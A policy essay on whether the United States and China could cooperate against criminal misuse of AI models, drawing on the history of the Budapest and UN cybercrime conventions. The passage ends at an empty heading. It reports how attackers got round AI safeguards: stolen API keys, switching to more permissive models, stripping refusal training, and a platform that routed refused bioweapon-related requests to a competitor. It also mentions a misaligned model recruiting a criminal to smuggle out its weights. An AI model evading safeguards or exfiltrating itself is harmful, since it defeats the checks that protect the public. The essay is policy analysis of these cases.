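# Cooperation against AI misuse between rival countries: what the record on cybercrime suggests

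## What AI misuse is and why rival countries might need each other to stop it

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an AI model to cause harm. Examples include a fraudster using a chatbot to write fake letters from a bank and a hacker using a model to try to break into a company's network. The companies behind the leading models are nearly all American or Chinese. Someone refused by one company can try another, or can download a model and run it with no company watching, so the firms and government of one country cannot stop misuse on their own. It is harder to say whether two rival countries could work together to stop it, but the closest thing to a test is the long record of rivals trying to cooperate against cybercrime.

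Researchers usually distinguish misuse from other AI harms by who, if anyone, intends the harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper by Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), defines misuse as a user intentionally having an AI system do harm that its developer did not want. Misalignment is when the system itself knowingly acts against the developer's intent, and a mistake is when it does harm without knowing it. In the paper's example of a mistake, an AI agent running a power grid burns out a transmission line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance. The paper separates these categories because their remedies differ. Ordinary testing prevents many mistakes, while guarding against a hostile user calls for monitoring and limits on access. One event can fall into two categories, since a misaligned model might recruit a criminal to help it smuggle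 out a copy of itself.

In AI misuse, the model may be following its instructions perfectly. The user brings the harmful aim, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) puts it, and the model changes what that user can accomplish. How much it changes depends on the user's skill, the model's reliability, and the tools and information available, so the same model can help one criminal a great deal and another hardly at all.

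### What a provider can see and stop

A provider is a company that develops an AI model or offers it to users. Most people use hosted models, which run on a provider's servers, so the provider can examine both the requests and the answers. It can also train the model to decline harmful requests, filter traffic automatically, reserve the riskiest abilities for vetted customers, and close accounts. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, says on a page called *Threat Intelligence* that its investigators detect suspicious activity, work out what the user was doing and (where the evidence allows) who the user is, ban the accounts, improve the safeguards, and share what they learned with governments, other companies or the public.

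An AI provider sometimes detects misuse before anyone else does. Social media companies usually find a propaganda campaign after its posts are already circulating, whereas Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes campaigns that the company found while the operators were still choosing targets and drafting text. Once such a campaign goes live, Anthropic has to rely on outside researchers and press reports to learn what happened. Closing an account also does not necessarily stop the person using it. One French-speaking activist hacker attacked European political parties for a month using only stolen API keys, the passwords that let a customer's software use a hosted model. The hacker's traffic blended in with that of the keys' rightful owners.

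Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, which are the numbers that training produces, and run the model without the developer's knowledge. Moonshot, a Chinese company, released its Kimi K3.1 Pro both as a hosted service and as downloadable weights within a fortnight. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, tried the hosted version on 23 October, when Moonshot was promising the weights by 4 November. During those twelve days, Moonshot could have cut off any user. It can still close accounts on its own servers, but it cannot stop people from running copies they have downloaded.

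That loss is permanent. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, explains that the developer can no longer watch for misuse, ban users, repair safeguards on copies already released, or withdraw the model. Users can remove the training that makes a model refuse requests. When AISI tested recent open-weight models on hacking exercises, safeguards hardly hindered its testers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, summarised in IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, adds that misuse of these models is harder to trace as well as to prevent. Open-weight models also have considerable benefits, which AISI acknowledges. A hospital or a bank can run one without sending its data to anyone, adapt it, and count on it not to change or disappear.

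### Who makes the leading models

On 3 December 2026 the best publicly available model was American and the best open-weight model was Chinese. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared them on a common index. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. The Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 337, which an earlier Anthropic model had reached 93 days before. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, had 323 and was about six months behind. Kimi was even closer on another index. According to Willison, when it came out in October it scored above the OpenAI and Google models of the time, and only one Anthropic model beat it.

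Estimates of how far Chinese models lag behind American ones vary with the test. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier in general ability. AISI tested only hacking skills and found that the same model matched an American one released five months earlier on short tasks, but did worse on long simulated attacks. Both tests were done before Kimi K3.1 Pro was released. Even by CAISI's estimate, a criminal who loses access to the best American models and switches to a Chinese one gives up less than a year of progress.

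### Safety arbitrage

In *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?*, a Brookings Institution interview, Hass and Chan use the term "safety arbitrage" for such a criminal's search for the least restrictive model available in either country. More broadly, the term means choosing a model or a country to avoid safeguards elsewhere.

The best-documented case that looks like an attacker choosing a more permissive model because others have stricter controls comes from Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks. A hacker in the Chinese city of Zhuhai set up American and Chinese models side by side, then used DeepSeek for the automated attacks. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had blocked requests that broke its rules, and that it had disabled an account it believed the hacker was using. Unit 42 concludes that controls like these probably drove the hacker to the most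 permissive model. That may be right, but the hacker had barely tried Anthropic's tool, and price could also explain the choice. In AISI's tests, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with an Anthropic model and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. The automated attacks all failed, and the hacker carried out the successful break-ins largely by hand.

Many malicious users combine AI models without giving any of them up for good. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes Chinese-language accounts that used ChatGPT for help with phishing and malware and also asked it about automating more of the work through DeepSeek. In a February 2026 report with the same title, OpenAI wrote that threat actors may use different models at different stages of an operation.

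It is less clear how many criminals have moved to open-weight models. The trade outlet IT Brief UK reported on a study of criminal forums in which users complained about the restrictions on Claude, ChatGPT and Grok, and increasingly preferred downloadable models such as Qwen and Mistral. But in Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026), Aaron Walton of the security company Expel said that hackers were still more likely to use Claude and ChatGPT, because open models require expertise and computing power. Both can be true, since people complain most about the tools they still use. The obstacles Walton names will shrink as open models become cheaper and easier to run.

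### Why China and the United States might both want this

Both countries have victims, and the argument for cooperation would be weak if only one did. The Zhuhai hacker's automated attacks targeted systems inside China. Anthropic also found a group of Chinese-speaking operators, probably living in Changsha, who used Claude against some fifty organisations around the world and reserved their hands-on break-ins for victims in China. Anthropic, an American company, therefore held evidence of crimes against Chinese companies.

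The same group shows the limits of the common interest. Two of its members were undergraduates, and one was applying for a job in offensive hacking at a Chinese security firm. The group also scouted foreign governments' networks and gathered material that matched state intelligence priorities, and Anthropic classes the operation as espionage. No government will help a rival catch people who spy on its behalf, so rivals are unlikely to cooperate against state-linked actors, meaning those who work for a government or under its protection. These actors are also often hard to tell from ordinary criminals.

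Hass and Chan therefore confine their case to non-state actors such as terrorist groups and criminal networks. US Treasury officials set the same scope for talks on AI before President Trump's meeting with President Xi in Beijing in May 2026. Chan argues that because the United States and China are both potential targets and build the most advanced systems, they can take practical steps without trusting each other and while competing as hard as before.

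### An invented case

The following case is invented. A ransomware gang, which locks its victims' files and demands payment to release them, works from a country other than the United States or China. The police there leave it alone as long as its victims are foreign. The gang uses an American provider's hosted model in its attacks. The provider notices, closes the gang's accounts and keeps the records. Within a day the gang has opened accounts with a Chinese provider, whose staff don't know about the ban. Some weeks later the Chinese provider closes those accounts too, and the gang downloads an open-weight model and continues its attacks, running the model on its own machines. By then it has locked the files of a hospital group in Ohio and a car-parts manufacturer in Zhejiang.

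Real attacks already come close to parts of this. *3AM Hits European Schools* (Baciu, November 2026) describes a ransomware attack that a human operator and an AI agent carried out together. Axios reported on a lone hacker who automated most of a ransomware attack, including the negotiation with the victim. The automation was clumsy, and the model may have made up the payment address.

The invented gang is hard to catch because the evidence is scattered. The American provider has the gang's first requests and perhaps a payment trail, and the Chinese provider has the later requests. Investigators in each country have one victim's damaged computers. No provider has records of the last stage. The police who could make an arrest don't want to. A warning from the American company to the Chinese one would have helped most on the first day, when there were still accounts to watch for and close.

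### Levels and forms of cooperation

Governments could deal with each other directly, by treaty, through diplomats or over an incident channel, which is an agreed line for warning each other of serious AI incidents. At a lower level, police forces could work together on a case, and so could response teams (often known as CERTs), which handle computer security incidents for a country or an organisation. Companies could also deal with each other, as far as the law allows, without waiting for governments, police or response teams. In the gang's case, the justice ministries might exchange evidence for a trial, the response teams might exchange technical traces of the attacks, and the two providers might tell each other whom they had banned.

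At each level, the two sides can cooperate closely or loosely. Joint action means planning and acting together, as when two police forces agree to make arrests on the same morning. It is the most demanding form of cooperation because each side has to reveal its plans beforehand. In an exchange of information, one side tells the other what it knows, and each decides alone what to do. For example, Anthropic removed an account that was producing Russian propaganda in the Central African Republic after a tip from an outside group, All Eyes on Wagner, which had no power over the account.

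Parallel action requires no contact, so it survives even the worst political relations. OpenAI, for example, had disabled the account it linked to the Zhuhai hacker before Unit 42 got in touch. But the lack of contact also let the hypothetical gang start again with the second provider. Common standards can reduce this problem. Of the steps that Hass and Chan discuss, nonbinding safety guidelines would let each country's companies act alike without talking, and limited sharing of misuse attempts would be an exchange of information. They also want an emergency hotline, the only step for which Chan raises the possibility of a coordinated response.

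### Why cybercrime is the closest precedent

Cybercrime posed most of these problems first. An attacker in one country can use servers in a second to rob people in a third, and no police force has authority in all three. The attacks are also fast. In one case that Anthropic investigated, criminals went from a single stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. States take far longer than that to answer each other's formal requests for evidence.

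Private companies hold much of that evidence. Unit 42, a team at an American firm, learned of the Zhuhai hacker only because the hacker's AI agent had accidentally exposed its working files to the internet. Cybercriminals also have safe havens, countries that do not pursue criminals who attack victims abroad. Russia is the usual example. States have had decades to try remedies for these problems, including two international treaties, and we can examine the results.

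AI differs from this precedent in two ways, one that makes cooperation easier and one that makes it harder. The first is that there are few leading providers. The servers, domain names and payment services that cybercriminals rely on belong to thousands of firms in scores of countries, so a warning has to reach many people to do much good. A handful of American and Chinese companies run the most capable hosted models, so an understanding among them would cover a large share of what a gang would most like to use.

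The second difference is that some AI models can be downloaded. Police can seize a criminal's server and a registrar can suspend a domain, but nobody can recall a model's weights once they are released. This is partly an old problem, since hacking tools cannot be recalled either. But a downloadable model is also a general-purpose product with many lawful users, so no government is likely to treat it as contraband. Anything that providers achieve together on hosted models therefore lasts only until downloadable models catch up. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare. In its hacking tests, that gap shrank from between six and ten months through most of 2025 to between four and seven months in 2026.

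## Agreeing on what counts as a crime: the two cybercrime treaties

A government that receives a foreign request for help with a criminal case often checks first whether the conduct would be a crime in its own country, and can usually refuse if it would not. Lawyers call this condition dual criminality. States that want to help each other against cybercrime therefore have to agree early on which acts they will all treat as crimes. They have tried twice to reach a worldwide agreement. European countries and a few partners wrote the first treaty, the Budapest Convention of 2001, which Russia and China never joined. Russia proposed the second, the UN Convention against Cybercrime, hoping to replace the first, but the resulting treaty is very similar to it.

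### The Budapest Convention

The Council of Europe, a legal and human rights organisation separate from the European Union, drafted the Budapest Convention with a few non-member countries. States that join the convention must outlaw a set of acts, give their police powers to secure electronic evidence, and help investigators from the other states that have joined. The acts include breaking into a computer, intercepting or damaging data, supplying tools for these acts, and computer fraud. *Procedure as Substance in the UN Cybercrime Convention* (Fidler, 2025) calls this an "ordinary crime" approach, because a typical anti-hacking law would contain the same offences.

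By August 2026 the convention had 82 member countries, according to *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against 'extremism'*, an explainer by the independent Russian news outlet Meduza. Members include the United States, Canada, Brazil, Nigeria and the Philippines.

Russia helped prepare the convention but was the only Council of Europe member that never signed it, citing sovereignty. Article 32 lets police in one member country access data in another without asking that country's government, if the data is public or someone with the authority to disclose it consents. According to OCCRP's *Critics Say Russia Wants UN Cyber Treaty to Harm Rights, Protect Criminals*, the Russian official Andrey Krutskikh and the academic Anatoly Streltsov argued in 2014 that the convention violates state sovereignty by permitting cross-border investigations.

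Alexander Seger, a former executive secretary of the Budapest Convention's committee, doubts that this was the real reason. Seger notes in Just Security that G8 ministers had agreed on the same rule in Moscow in 1999. In Seger's view, Russia stayed out because most members did not share its wish to control information, and because it had little interest in effective cooperation. Seger is not a neutral source, but Russia's other agreements support the point about information. In 2009 it joined China and four Central Asian states in a pact against "harmful" information, including information that distorts how people see their political system.

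China had no part in drafting the Budapest Convention, and its idea of cybercrime was closer to Russia's. Fidler writes that the two countries' joint approach counts acts that threaten the security of the state as cybercrime. Propp and Kennedy-Mayo (2025) report in *From Budapest to Hanoi* that many countries in the Global South see the Budapest Convention as a European text that does not represent them. Arab states and the African Union wrote their own cybercrime treaties, whose offences included political insults and spreading religious fanaticism. By the time Russia put a draft before the UN, existing treaties already defined cybercrime in different ways.

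### From Russia's draft to a UN negotiation

Russia lobbied for a UN cybercrime treaty at a crime congress in Brazil in 2010 but got only a group of experts to study the question. The group met seven times in ten years without agreeing that the world needed a treaty. A draft UN study recommended one in 2013, which is why the UN never adopted the study, according to a submission to the negotiators by the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime (GI-TOC (2024)). The mainly Western supporters of the Budapest Convention thought the existing convention was enough.

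In October 2017 Russia sent the UN a full draft of a cybercrime treaty, which alarmed many governments because it dealt with extremism and terrorism in vague terms. Two years later Russia took the proposal for a treaty to the General Assembly, which set up a committee to negotiate one in December 2019, although fewer than half of the UN's members voted for the resolution.

The pandemic delayed the start of negotiations. Russia submitted a new draft in July 2021, and the first session opened in New York in early 2022, four days after Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Ukraine stayed out of the talks for political reasons. Nearly every other country joined and kept taking part for two and a half years while the war went on.

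*Is Anyone Happy With the UN Cybercrime Convention?* (Bannelier and Lostri, 2024) divides the negotiators into roughly three camps. Russia and China led the states that wanted to criminalise a wide range of conduct online. Western countries wanted to stay close to the Budapest Convention. A large middle group cared most about training, technical help and a say in the rules, which the Budapest Convention had not given them.

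Most of the argument was about which crimes to list. Russia, China, Iran and India pressed for offences that included speech deemed to promote terrorism or extremism or to threaten national security, according to Just Security's *The Promise and Peril of the U.N. Convention Against Cybercrime*. Russia's proposals also included "incitement to subversive or armed activities". In a statement to the last session, the Russian Federation (2024) defended its list by citing the massacre at the Crocus City Hall near Moscow that March. The delegation argued that the attackers had used online communications to prepare it, and that no worldwide legal mechanism existed for cooperating against such crimes.

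The Western states and their allies refused to include an offence of extremism in the treaty, even though terrorists organise online and police need evidence from abroad to catch them. Countries disagree about who is an extremist, and the offence would have let each government use its own definition.

### The votes of August 2024

The committee failed to finish in February 2024 and needed an extra session that summer. On 8 August, with a text ready for approval, Iran forced seven votes on deleting parts of it, including three on the main protections for human rights. The United Nations' *Report of the Ad Hoc Committee to Elaborate a Comprehensive International Convention* (2024) lists how each country voted.

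| Provision that Iran wanted to delete | For deletion | Against | Abstaining | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reading of the treaty may permit the suppression of human rights (Article 6, paragraph 2) | 23 | 102 | 26 | For | Abstained |
| Investigative powers need safeguards such as proportionality (Article 24) | 11 | 110 | 30 | For | No vote recorded |
| States need not help with a request that aims at persecution (Article 40, paragraph 22) | 25 | 109 | 17 | For | For |

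China was more cautious than Russia and voted with it only on the clause that affects cooperation most directly. India also voted to delete both that clause and the first one, so the division was not simply between democracies and their rivals. All seven proposals failed. The committee then approved the whole text without a vote, so Russia, China and Iran let through a treaty with safeguards that they had tried to weaken or declined to defend.

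The General Assembly adopted the convention on 24 December 2024. Russia had objected even to the word "cybercrime", and negotiators compromised on a title of more than thirty words.

### What the convention covers

Eleven articles of the final text define offences (Council of the European Union, *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*, 2025). They cover breaking into computer systems, intercepting data, damaging data, disrupting systems, and dealing in hacking tools or passwords meant for any of these. They also cover forgery and fraud by computer, child sexual abuse material, the grooming of children, sharing intimate images without consent, and laundering the proceeds of crime. None covers extremism, subversion or false information. Seger notes that negotiators copied the core of the treaty from the Budapest Convention.

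The offences do not mention AI either, but they mostly apply whether or not a criminal uses it. Anjum and Abdalla (2026) explain in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* that the convention is neutral about technology. Someone who breaks into a network with a chatbot's help commits the same crime as someone who does it without one. The ransomware gang in the invented case would have committed several of the listed offences against both its American and its Chinese victims. Extortion is not on the list, but locking someone's files without permission is already an offence.

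States that join must help each other with the eleven listed offences and also share electronic evidence of any "serious crime", meaning any offence with a maximum sentence of at least four years in prison. A murder case in which the only clue is a text message would qualify, as would many fraud, drug and terrorism cases that involve no hacking. Russia did not get its longer list of offences, but this rule gives it a way to seek electronic evidence of many of the same crimes, if the other state agrees.

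Fidler therefore describes the convention as a mutual legal assistance treaty for the whole world. Mutual legal assistance is the formal procedure by which one state obtains evidence for another's criminal case. The Budapest Convention largely leaves this procedure to bilateral treaties, which the United States, whose companies hold much of the evidence, has been reluctant to sign. The UN convention provides the procedure, which matters a great deal to countries that have no such treaty with the United States.

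### When a state can refuse

The convention's dual criminality test is met if a hacker's conduct is a crime in both countries, even if one treats it as fraud and the other as damage to property. If the conduct is a crime in only one country, the other may decline to help, but may still choose to help. Extradition normally requires dual criminality too.

The rule is looser for a request to preserve data, which asks a state to make a company keep records while the formal request for them is prepared. Under Article 42, a state generally cannot demand dual criminality before it preserves data, although it can reserve the right to do so for crimes outside the convention's list. The preservation must last at least sixty days. This could be one of the more useful provisions for AI misuse, because a provider may otherwise delete a banned user's conversations before any prosecutor obtains them.

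Even when both countries treat the act as a crime, a government can refuse a request for evidence if it considers that helping would harm its "sovereignty, security, *ordre public* or other essential interests". It can also refuse if it has substantial grounds to think that the request is meant to punish someone for their race, religion, nationality or political opinions, among other things. It has to give reasons for any refusal, but it decides for itself what its essential interests are.

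These clauses protect criminals as well as dissidents. A European government can use them to keep an exiled journalist's messages from the police of the country the journalist fled, but Russia can also use them to keep a hacker's records from the FBI. The extradition rules can also shield criminals. A country that refuses to extradite its own citizen must, if asked, refer the case to its own prosecutors, who treat it like any comparable domestic case. If those prosecutors habitually ignore hackers who attack foreigners, the treaty gives the requesting country no way to make them bring charges.

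### The objections and the reply

A dozen human rights organisations urged governments not to sign. They objected mainly to the four-year rule. Each country sets its own sentences, so a government that punishes online criticism with five years in prison makes it a serious crime under the treaty and can ask other members for evidence. Katitza Rodriguez of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, called on states to vote against the treaty. Bannelier and Lostri add that the safeguards depend heavily on each country's domestic law. For instance, the treaty lists review by a judge among the protections that states should provide "as appropriate".

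Unusually, technology companies made many of the same arguments, and most stayed away from the signing ceremony. They worried that the hacking offences could apply to researchers who test systems for flaws. They also noted that the article on corporate liability, unlike the one in the Budapest Convention, does not expressly require criminal intent. Propp and Kennedy-Mayo think a platform that removes users' posts could conceivably be charged with interfering with data. AI providers have reason to share the general worry about surveillance, because people tell chatbots a great deal and the UN convention requires each member to be able to order anyone in its territory to hand over stored data.

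Defenders of the treaty reply that democratic states won the argument over its scope. The Council of Europe's cybercrime staff, whom Propp and Kennedy-Mayo quote, call it "a narrow criminal justice treaty" that is largely consistent with the Budapest Convention. Its protections go further than those in the UN's earlier treaties on organised crime and corruption. American and British officials said that the treaty would probably pass with or without them, and that only members would have a say in how others interpret it. One US official expected that more countries would respond to American arrest warrants for cybercrime.

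Both sides are largely right, but about different parts of the treaty. The list of crimes is narrow, while the duty to share evidence is very wide. How much harm that duty does will depend on whether governments use their right to refuse, and Russia's delegation evidently expected them to. At the last session, according to Digital Watch, it argued that the text had so many human rights provisions that states could exploit them to avoid cooperating. The danger is greatest in countries with weak courts. Jason Pielemeier of the Global Network Initiative, a group of companies and rights organisations, worries less that Russia will get data from established democracies than that it will cite a UN treaty to press governments elsewhere.

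### Many signatures and three ratifications

Vietnam hosted the signing ceremony in Hanoi on 25 October 2025. Organisers and delegates had expected about thirty signatures, but there were 72. Vietnam signed first, followed by Russia and China. Britain, Australia and the European Union also signed, but the United States, India and Japan did not. States can sign until 31 December 2026 and can still join after that date.

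Ninety-six countries, including Canada and two-thirds of the EU's members, had signed the UN cybercrime convention when Propp (2026) published *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* on 4 December. The United States still had not. A signature alone does not bind a country to the treaty's obligations. The convention takes effect ninety days after forty countries ratify it, and only three had done so by then.

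The three are Azerbaijan, Qatar and Vietnam, as the Russian legal news agency RAPSI reported in *Переговоры по протоколу к Конвенции против киберпреступности начнутся в январе* (2026). Russia is not among them, although TASS reported that its deputy foreign minister, Dmitry Lyubinsky, urged other countries in May to join the treaty and bring it into force quickly. The Russian government planned to send the convention to parliament by the end of 2026 with reservations, which are declarations that a state does not accept certain provisions. In August, Meduza could not establish what the reservations would be. They could be minor, or they could weaken the duties that other countries would want Russia to accept.

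The American absence may matter more. Propp and Kennedy-Mayo point out that most of the data foreign police want is stored by companies on US territory, and they quote one organisation's view that the treaty's practical value would be close to zero without the United States. That is a fair description of what the treaty offers today against misuse of American AI models, though it goes a bit far as a general claim, since the convention could still help members that have no other agreement with each other. The Biden administration joined the consensus that adopted the text, and the Trump administration, which distrusts agreements of this kind, has left it under review.

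### Deadlock over who may attend

The committee met in Vienna in January 2026 to write rules of procedure for the conference of member states that will oversee the treaty. It could not agree on them, though the task had looked easier than its previous one.

The dispute was about whether companies, universities and campaign groups could attend the conference's meetings. Tennant, of the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, describes two camps. The EU, Japan and several Latin American countries wanted broad access, arguing that governments cannot fight cybercrime without the private sector. Russia and the African states, for whom Egypt spoke, wanted strict vetting and closed working groups. The American delegation, once a leading voice in the talks, was absent. After the African group rejected the final compromise, the chair, Brazilian ambassador Eduardo Paes Saboia, closed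 the agenda item and told delegates that cybercriminals would be cheering.

The UN also could not pay for a full week of interpreters, and Vietnam covered the difference. The meeting's failure does not prevent countries from ratifying the treaty, but it leaves them without an agreed way to monitor what members do. It also matters for AI, because companies hold most of the knowledge about misuse and would need to take part.

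### The proposed protocol

Russia got one concession for dropping its longer list of crimes: the resolution that adopted the convention also required the committee to negotiate a protocol, an additional treaty that could contain more offences. The first session will run from 18 to 29 January 2027, according to the Austrian Parliament's *Presidency note for the possible Protocol to the UN Convention against Cybercrime*, and a second is due in 2028. The committee will meet before it has settled its rules for the main treaty.

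Russia has submitted a draft that goes well beyond hacking to cover extremism, public disorder, statements about history, the criminal use of AI, and any other unlawful act that causes substantial harm through computer systems. In July 2026 a Russian prosecutor also asked for definitions relating to AI, as reported in RAPSI's *Генпрокуратура предложила расширить в конвенции ООН перечень киберпреступлений* (2026).

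China's proposal is shorter, and almost any country could accept parts of it, such as an offence of extortion. But China also wants to make it a crime to intentionally spread false information with AI. That offence would cover a fake recording of a bank manager, and might cover a satirical video of a president, depending on who decides what is false. Another clause could make firms liable for providing technical support, advertising or payments when they should have known that criminals were using their services. Anjum and Abdalla do not discuss whether "technical support" would include providing an AI model.

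CADE's *UN cybercrime protocol talks expose disagreements* reports that the United States considers the talks premature because nobody has yet tested the main treaty in practice. Brazil, Nigeria and Ecuador support the talks but want a limited result. Britain would ask whether each proposed offence falls outside the convention and whether other international agreements leave a real gap. Much AI misuse would fail that test. For example, AI-generated images of child sexual abuse are already a crime under existing treaties, according to the Council of Europe's *Cybercrime@CoE Update* (2026).

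Russia is unlikely to get its list adopted soon. The convention needs sixty members before they can consider adopting a protocol. They must then seek consensus, and can adopt the protocol by a two-thirds vote only if that fails. Russia and China had wanted a lower threshold. A protocol also binds only the countries that choose to join it.

### What the timetable means for an AI treaty

The UN convention was adopted five years after the resolution that launched it. Two years later, it still needs 37 more ratifications to take effect. If the General Assembly voted in January 2027 to negotiate a treaty on AI misuse and governments moved at the same pace, they would adopt a text early in 2032 and still be waiting for it to take effect at the start of 2034. OpenAI released ChatGPT nine months into the cybercrime negotiations. Downloadable models now trail the best closed ones by only months in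 hacking tests, so any treaty that named particular models or abilities would be out of date long before it took effect.

A treaty between only the United States and China might go faster. It would need two governments to agree instead of the 155 that attended the final cybercrime session, and there would be no pandemic to delay the start. But the hardest disagreement, over whether false or subversive speech is a crime, would remain, because those two governments are on opposite sides of it.

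An AI protocol to the UN convention would not be a quick alternative either. Only countries that belong to the convention can join its protocols, so the United States would first have to ratify a treaty it has not signed. Even friendly governments are slow to ratify protocols. The Budapest Convention's second protocol, which speeds up the sharing of electronic evidence, opened for signature in 2022, and by mid-2026 only four states had ratified it.

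The record on definitions is more encouraging. In the middle of a war, governments that deeply distrust each other agreed in the UN cybercrime convention on how to define hacking, computer fraud and the sexual exploitation of children. China and Russia have signed the convention. The United States has not, but it has long belonged to the Budapest Convention, from which the core of those definitions comes. An arrangement on AI misuse could use these definitions now, without waiting for a new treaty or for the UN convention to take effect, as long as it leaves out political speech.

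## Choosing which kinds of AI misuse to cover

Two governments can define a crime in the same words and still not want to help each other fight it. Espionage is illegal in both the United States and China, and each spies on the other. Anyone choosing topics for an arrangement on AI misuse therefore has to consider which kinds the two governments would want to cooperate against, as well as which kinds both outlaw.

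Four tests largely determine which kinds of misuse to cover. Both countries should have victims, because a government that only ever gives help will lose interest. Both should treat the conduct as a crime, so that police can act on a warning. Neither government should be protecting the culprits, or a warning sent to it may reach them. Finally, it must be possible to write a useful misuse report (a message from one company or agency to another about an attempt at misuse) without exposing political speech or secrets.

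The table applies the tests to six kinds of misuse, with the United States and China as the two countries.

| Kind of misuse | Victims in both countries | Crime in both | No government protects the culprits | Reports can avoid political speech and secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware and intrusion by criminals | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes |
| Fraud | Yes | In clear cases | Mostly | Yes |
| Child sexual abuse material | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
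| Help with biological or chemical weapons | Potentially | Yes | True of terrorists, not of state laboratories | With difficulty |
| Political disinformation | Yes | No | No | No |
| Espionage by state-linked actors | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Child sexual abuse material is the best category for China and the United States to cover, provided that they name it precisely. China bans pornography in general, while American law protects most pornography showing adults, so a Chinese report about "obscene" content might concern something lawful in the United States. Ransomware is nearly as good a choice. Some gangs have a safe haven in a third country such as Russia, so arrests are unlikely, but American and Chinese providers could still warn each other.

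Fraud is a good candidate, though some cases are unclear. OpenAI found ChatGPT accounts running a dating scam that probably cheated hundreds of Indonesian men a month, as Sophia (2026) reported for Reuters. Other accounts posed as law firms and American police to target previous fraud victims. Police almost anywhere would recognise these as crimes. Anthropic describes a less clear case, in which an app studio based in China used Claude to run more than 4,700 invented personas on over twenty dating apps. In two weeks of April 2026, the personas chatted with at least 25,000 people, mostly through a service that the studio advertised as fully human and that charged for extra messages. Prosecutors might disagree about whether this is fraud or a matter for a consumer regulator. An arrangement would do better to start with plain cases, such as impersonating the police to take someone's money.

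### Biological and chemical weapons

Both countries have good reason to cover biological weapons, since they belong to the treaties that ban them and an engineered disease would not stop at a border. But the users who worry a provider may turn out to be scientists with government funding. In September 2026 Anthropic published five cases in which people had used Claude for biology that could support weapons development, and all five involved working scientists.

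In one case, a user asked Claude to help write a grant application for research on chikungunya, a virus that mosquitoes spread. The project, at a military research institute, would have looked for mutations that make the virus spread more easily and evade immunity, then engineered them into live virus. Anthropic's safety filter blocked the request. The user was on a platform that served dozens of biologists in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. The platform's developer had built it to pass refused requests to a competitor's model, a form of safety arbitrage, and later added a software test that failed if a forbidden prompt reached Claude.

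Anthropic did not name the countries or accuse the scientists of meaning harm, since similar experiments can help develop vaccines. A government that pays for such work is unlikely to welcome a foreign company's report about it. The two sides could instead cover individuals and groups trying to make a weapon, and leave out research institutes. That would miss some dangerous work, including all five of Anthropic's cases, but it would still cover the cases where the two governments have the same interest. The reports would still need careful editing, because the user's questions and the model's answers could teach a reader how to do the work.

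### China's content rules and American usage policies

Political disinformation is unsuitable because the two sides define misuse differently. China's main rules for chatbots and image generators define it largely by what the output says. Article 4 of the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) requires services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbids content that promotes overthrowing the socialist system, harms national security or undermines social stability. The same list includes terrorism, extremism, violence, obscenity, and false and harmful information.

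Later rules have built on this list and kept its political items. A national standard on the safety of generative AI took effect in November 2025. Its forerunner named more than thirty risks, according to CSET's *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards*. Some of these, such as biased algorithms and leaks of personal data, worry regulators in many countries. In January 2026 an amendment to China's Cybersecurity Law added a general clause on monitoring AI risks, which could lead to more regulation, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China*. Rules for chatbots that imitate people followed on 15 July 2026, with their own list of forbidden content. The list in the draft covered threats to national security and illegal religious activities as well as gambling and violence, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *China proposes new rules to govern human-like AI*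 (2026).

American providers also forbid some political uses, but they look mainly at what the user is doing. Anthropic prohibits profiling dissidents and journalists, and running networks of fake accounts that hide who is behind them. Suppose a Chinese exile uses a chatbot to write an essay calling for the end of one-party rule, and a police officer in China uses another to compile a file on the exile. Article 4 forbids the exile's essay, while Anthropic's policy forbids the officer's file. If the two countries' providers agreed to report "political misuse" to each other, the Chinese company would report the exile and the American company would report the officer.

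The police officer is partly based on real cases. Anthropic banned accounts that it tied to Chinese city police and state security offices, which were used for what Chinese officials call "stability maintenance". One cyber police unit used Claude to help produce daily reports on sensitive incidents and to track the account of Li Ying, a dissident abroad who publishes protest footage from China as "Teacher Li". A user linked to a police academy got Claude to list ten private citizens for "control", after it first refused. A state security office asked for the gathering point and route of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver. These users were probably doing their jobs. The 2023 Measures would not have stopped them even if they had used a Chinese model, because the Measures cover services for the public in China and not a police force's internal tools.

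Anthropic also applies its rules to other countries' operations. It removed a French advertising agency that ran about seventy fake news sites for paying clients, and a network tied to an Iranian opposition group. Chinese officials would still struggle to accept the American definition as neutral. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) presents the company's work against misuse as part of building "democratic AI" and resisting authoritarian regimes.

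That report also describes a case in which an investigator could have learned very little from the content alone. Users who were probably in China posed as ordinary Americans and complained online that data centres were raising electricity bills. Many real Americans make the same complaint, and the posts linked to genuine news stories. The users broke OpenAI's rules by faking their identities. A filter that looked only for the opinion would also catch real Americans, whose speech is lawful. The governments that kept extremism out of the UN cybercrime convention had the same worry about making opinions a crime, and an AI arrangement has no better way to avoid the problem than to leave out political content.

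Companies should be equally selective about their other complaints. Anthropic counts distillation, training one model on another's answers, as misuse, but the Chinese AI companies it accuses of this are the same ones that would have to receive its warnings about criminals.

### Campaigns by states

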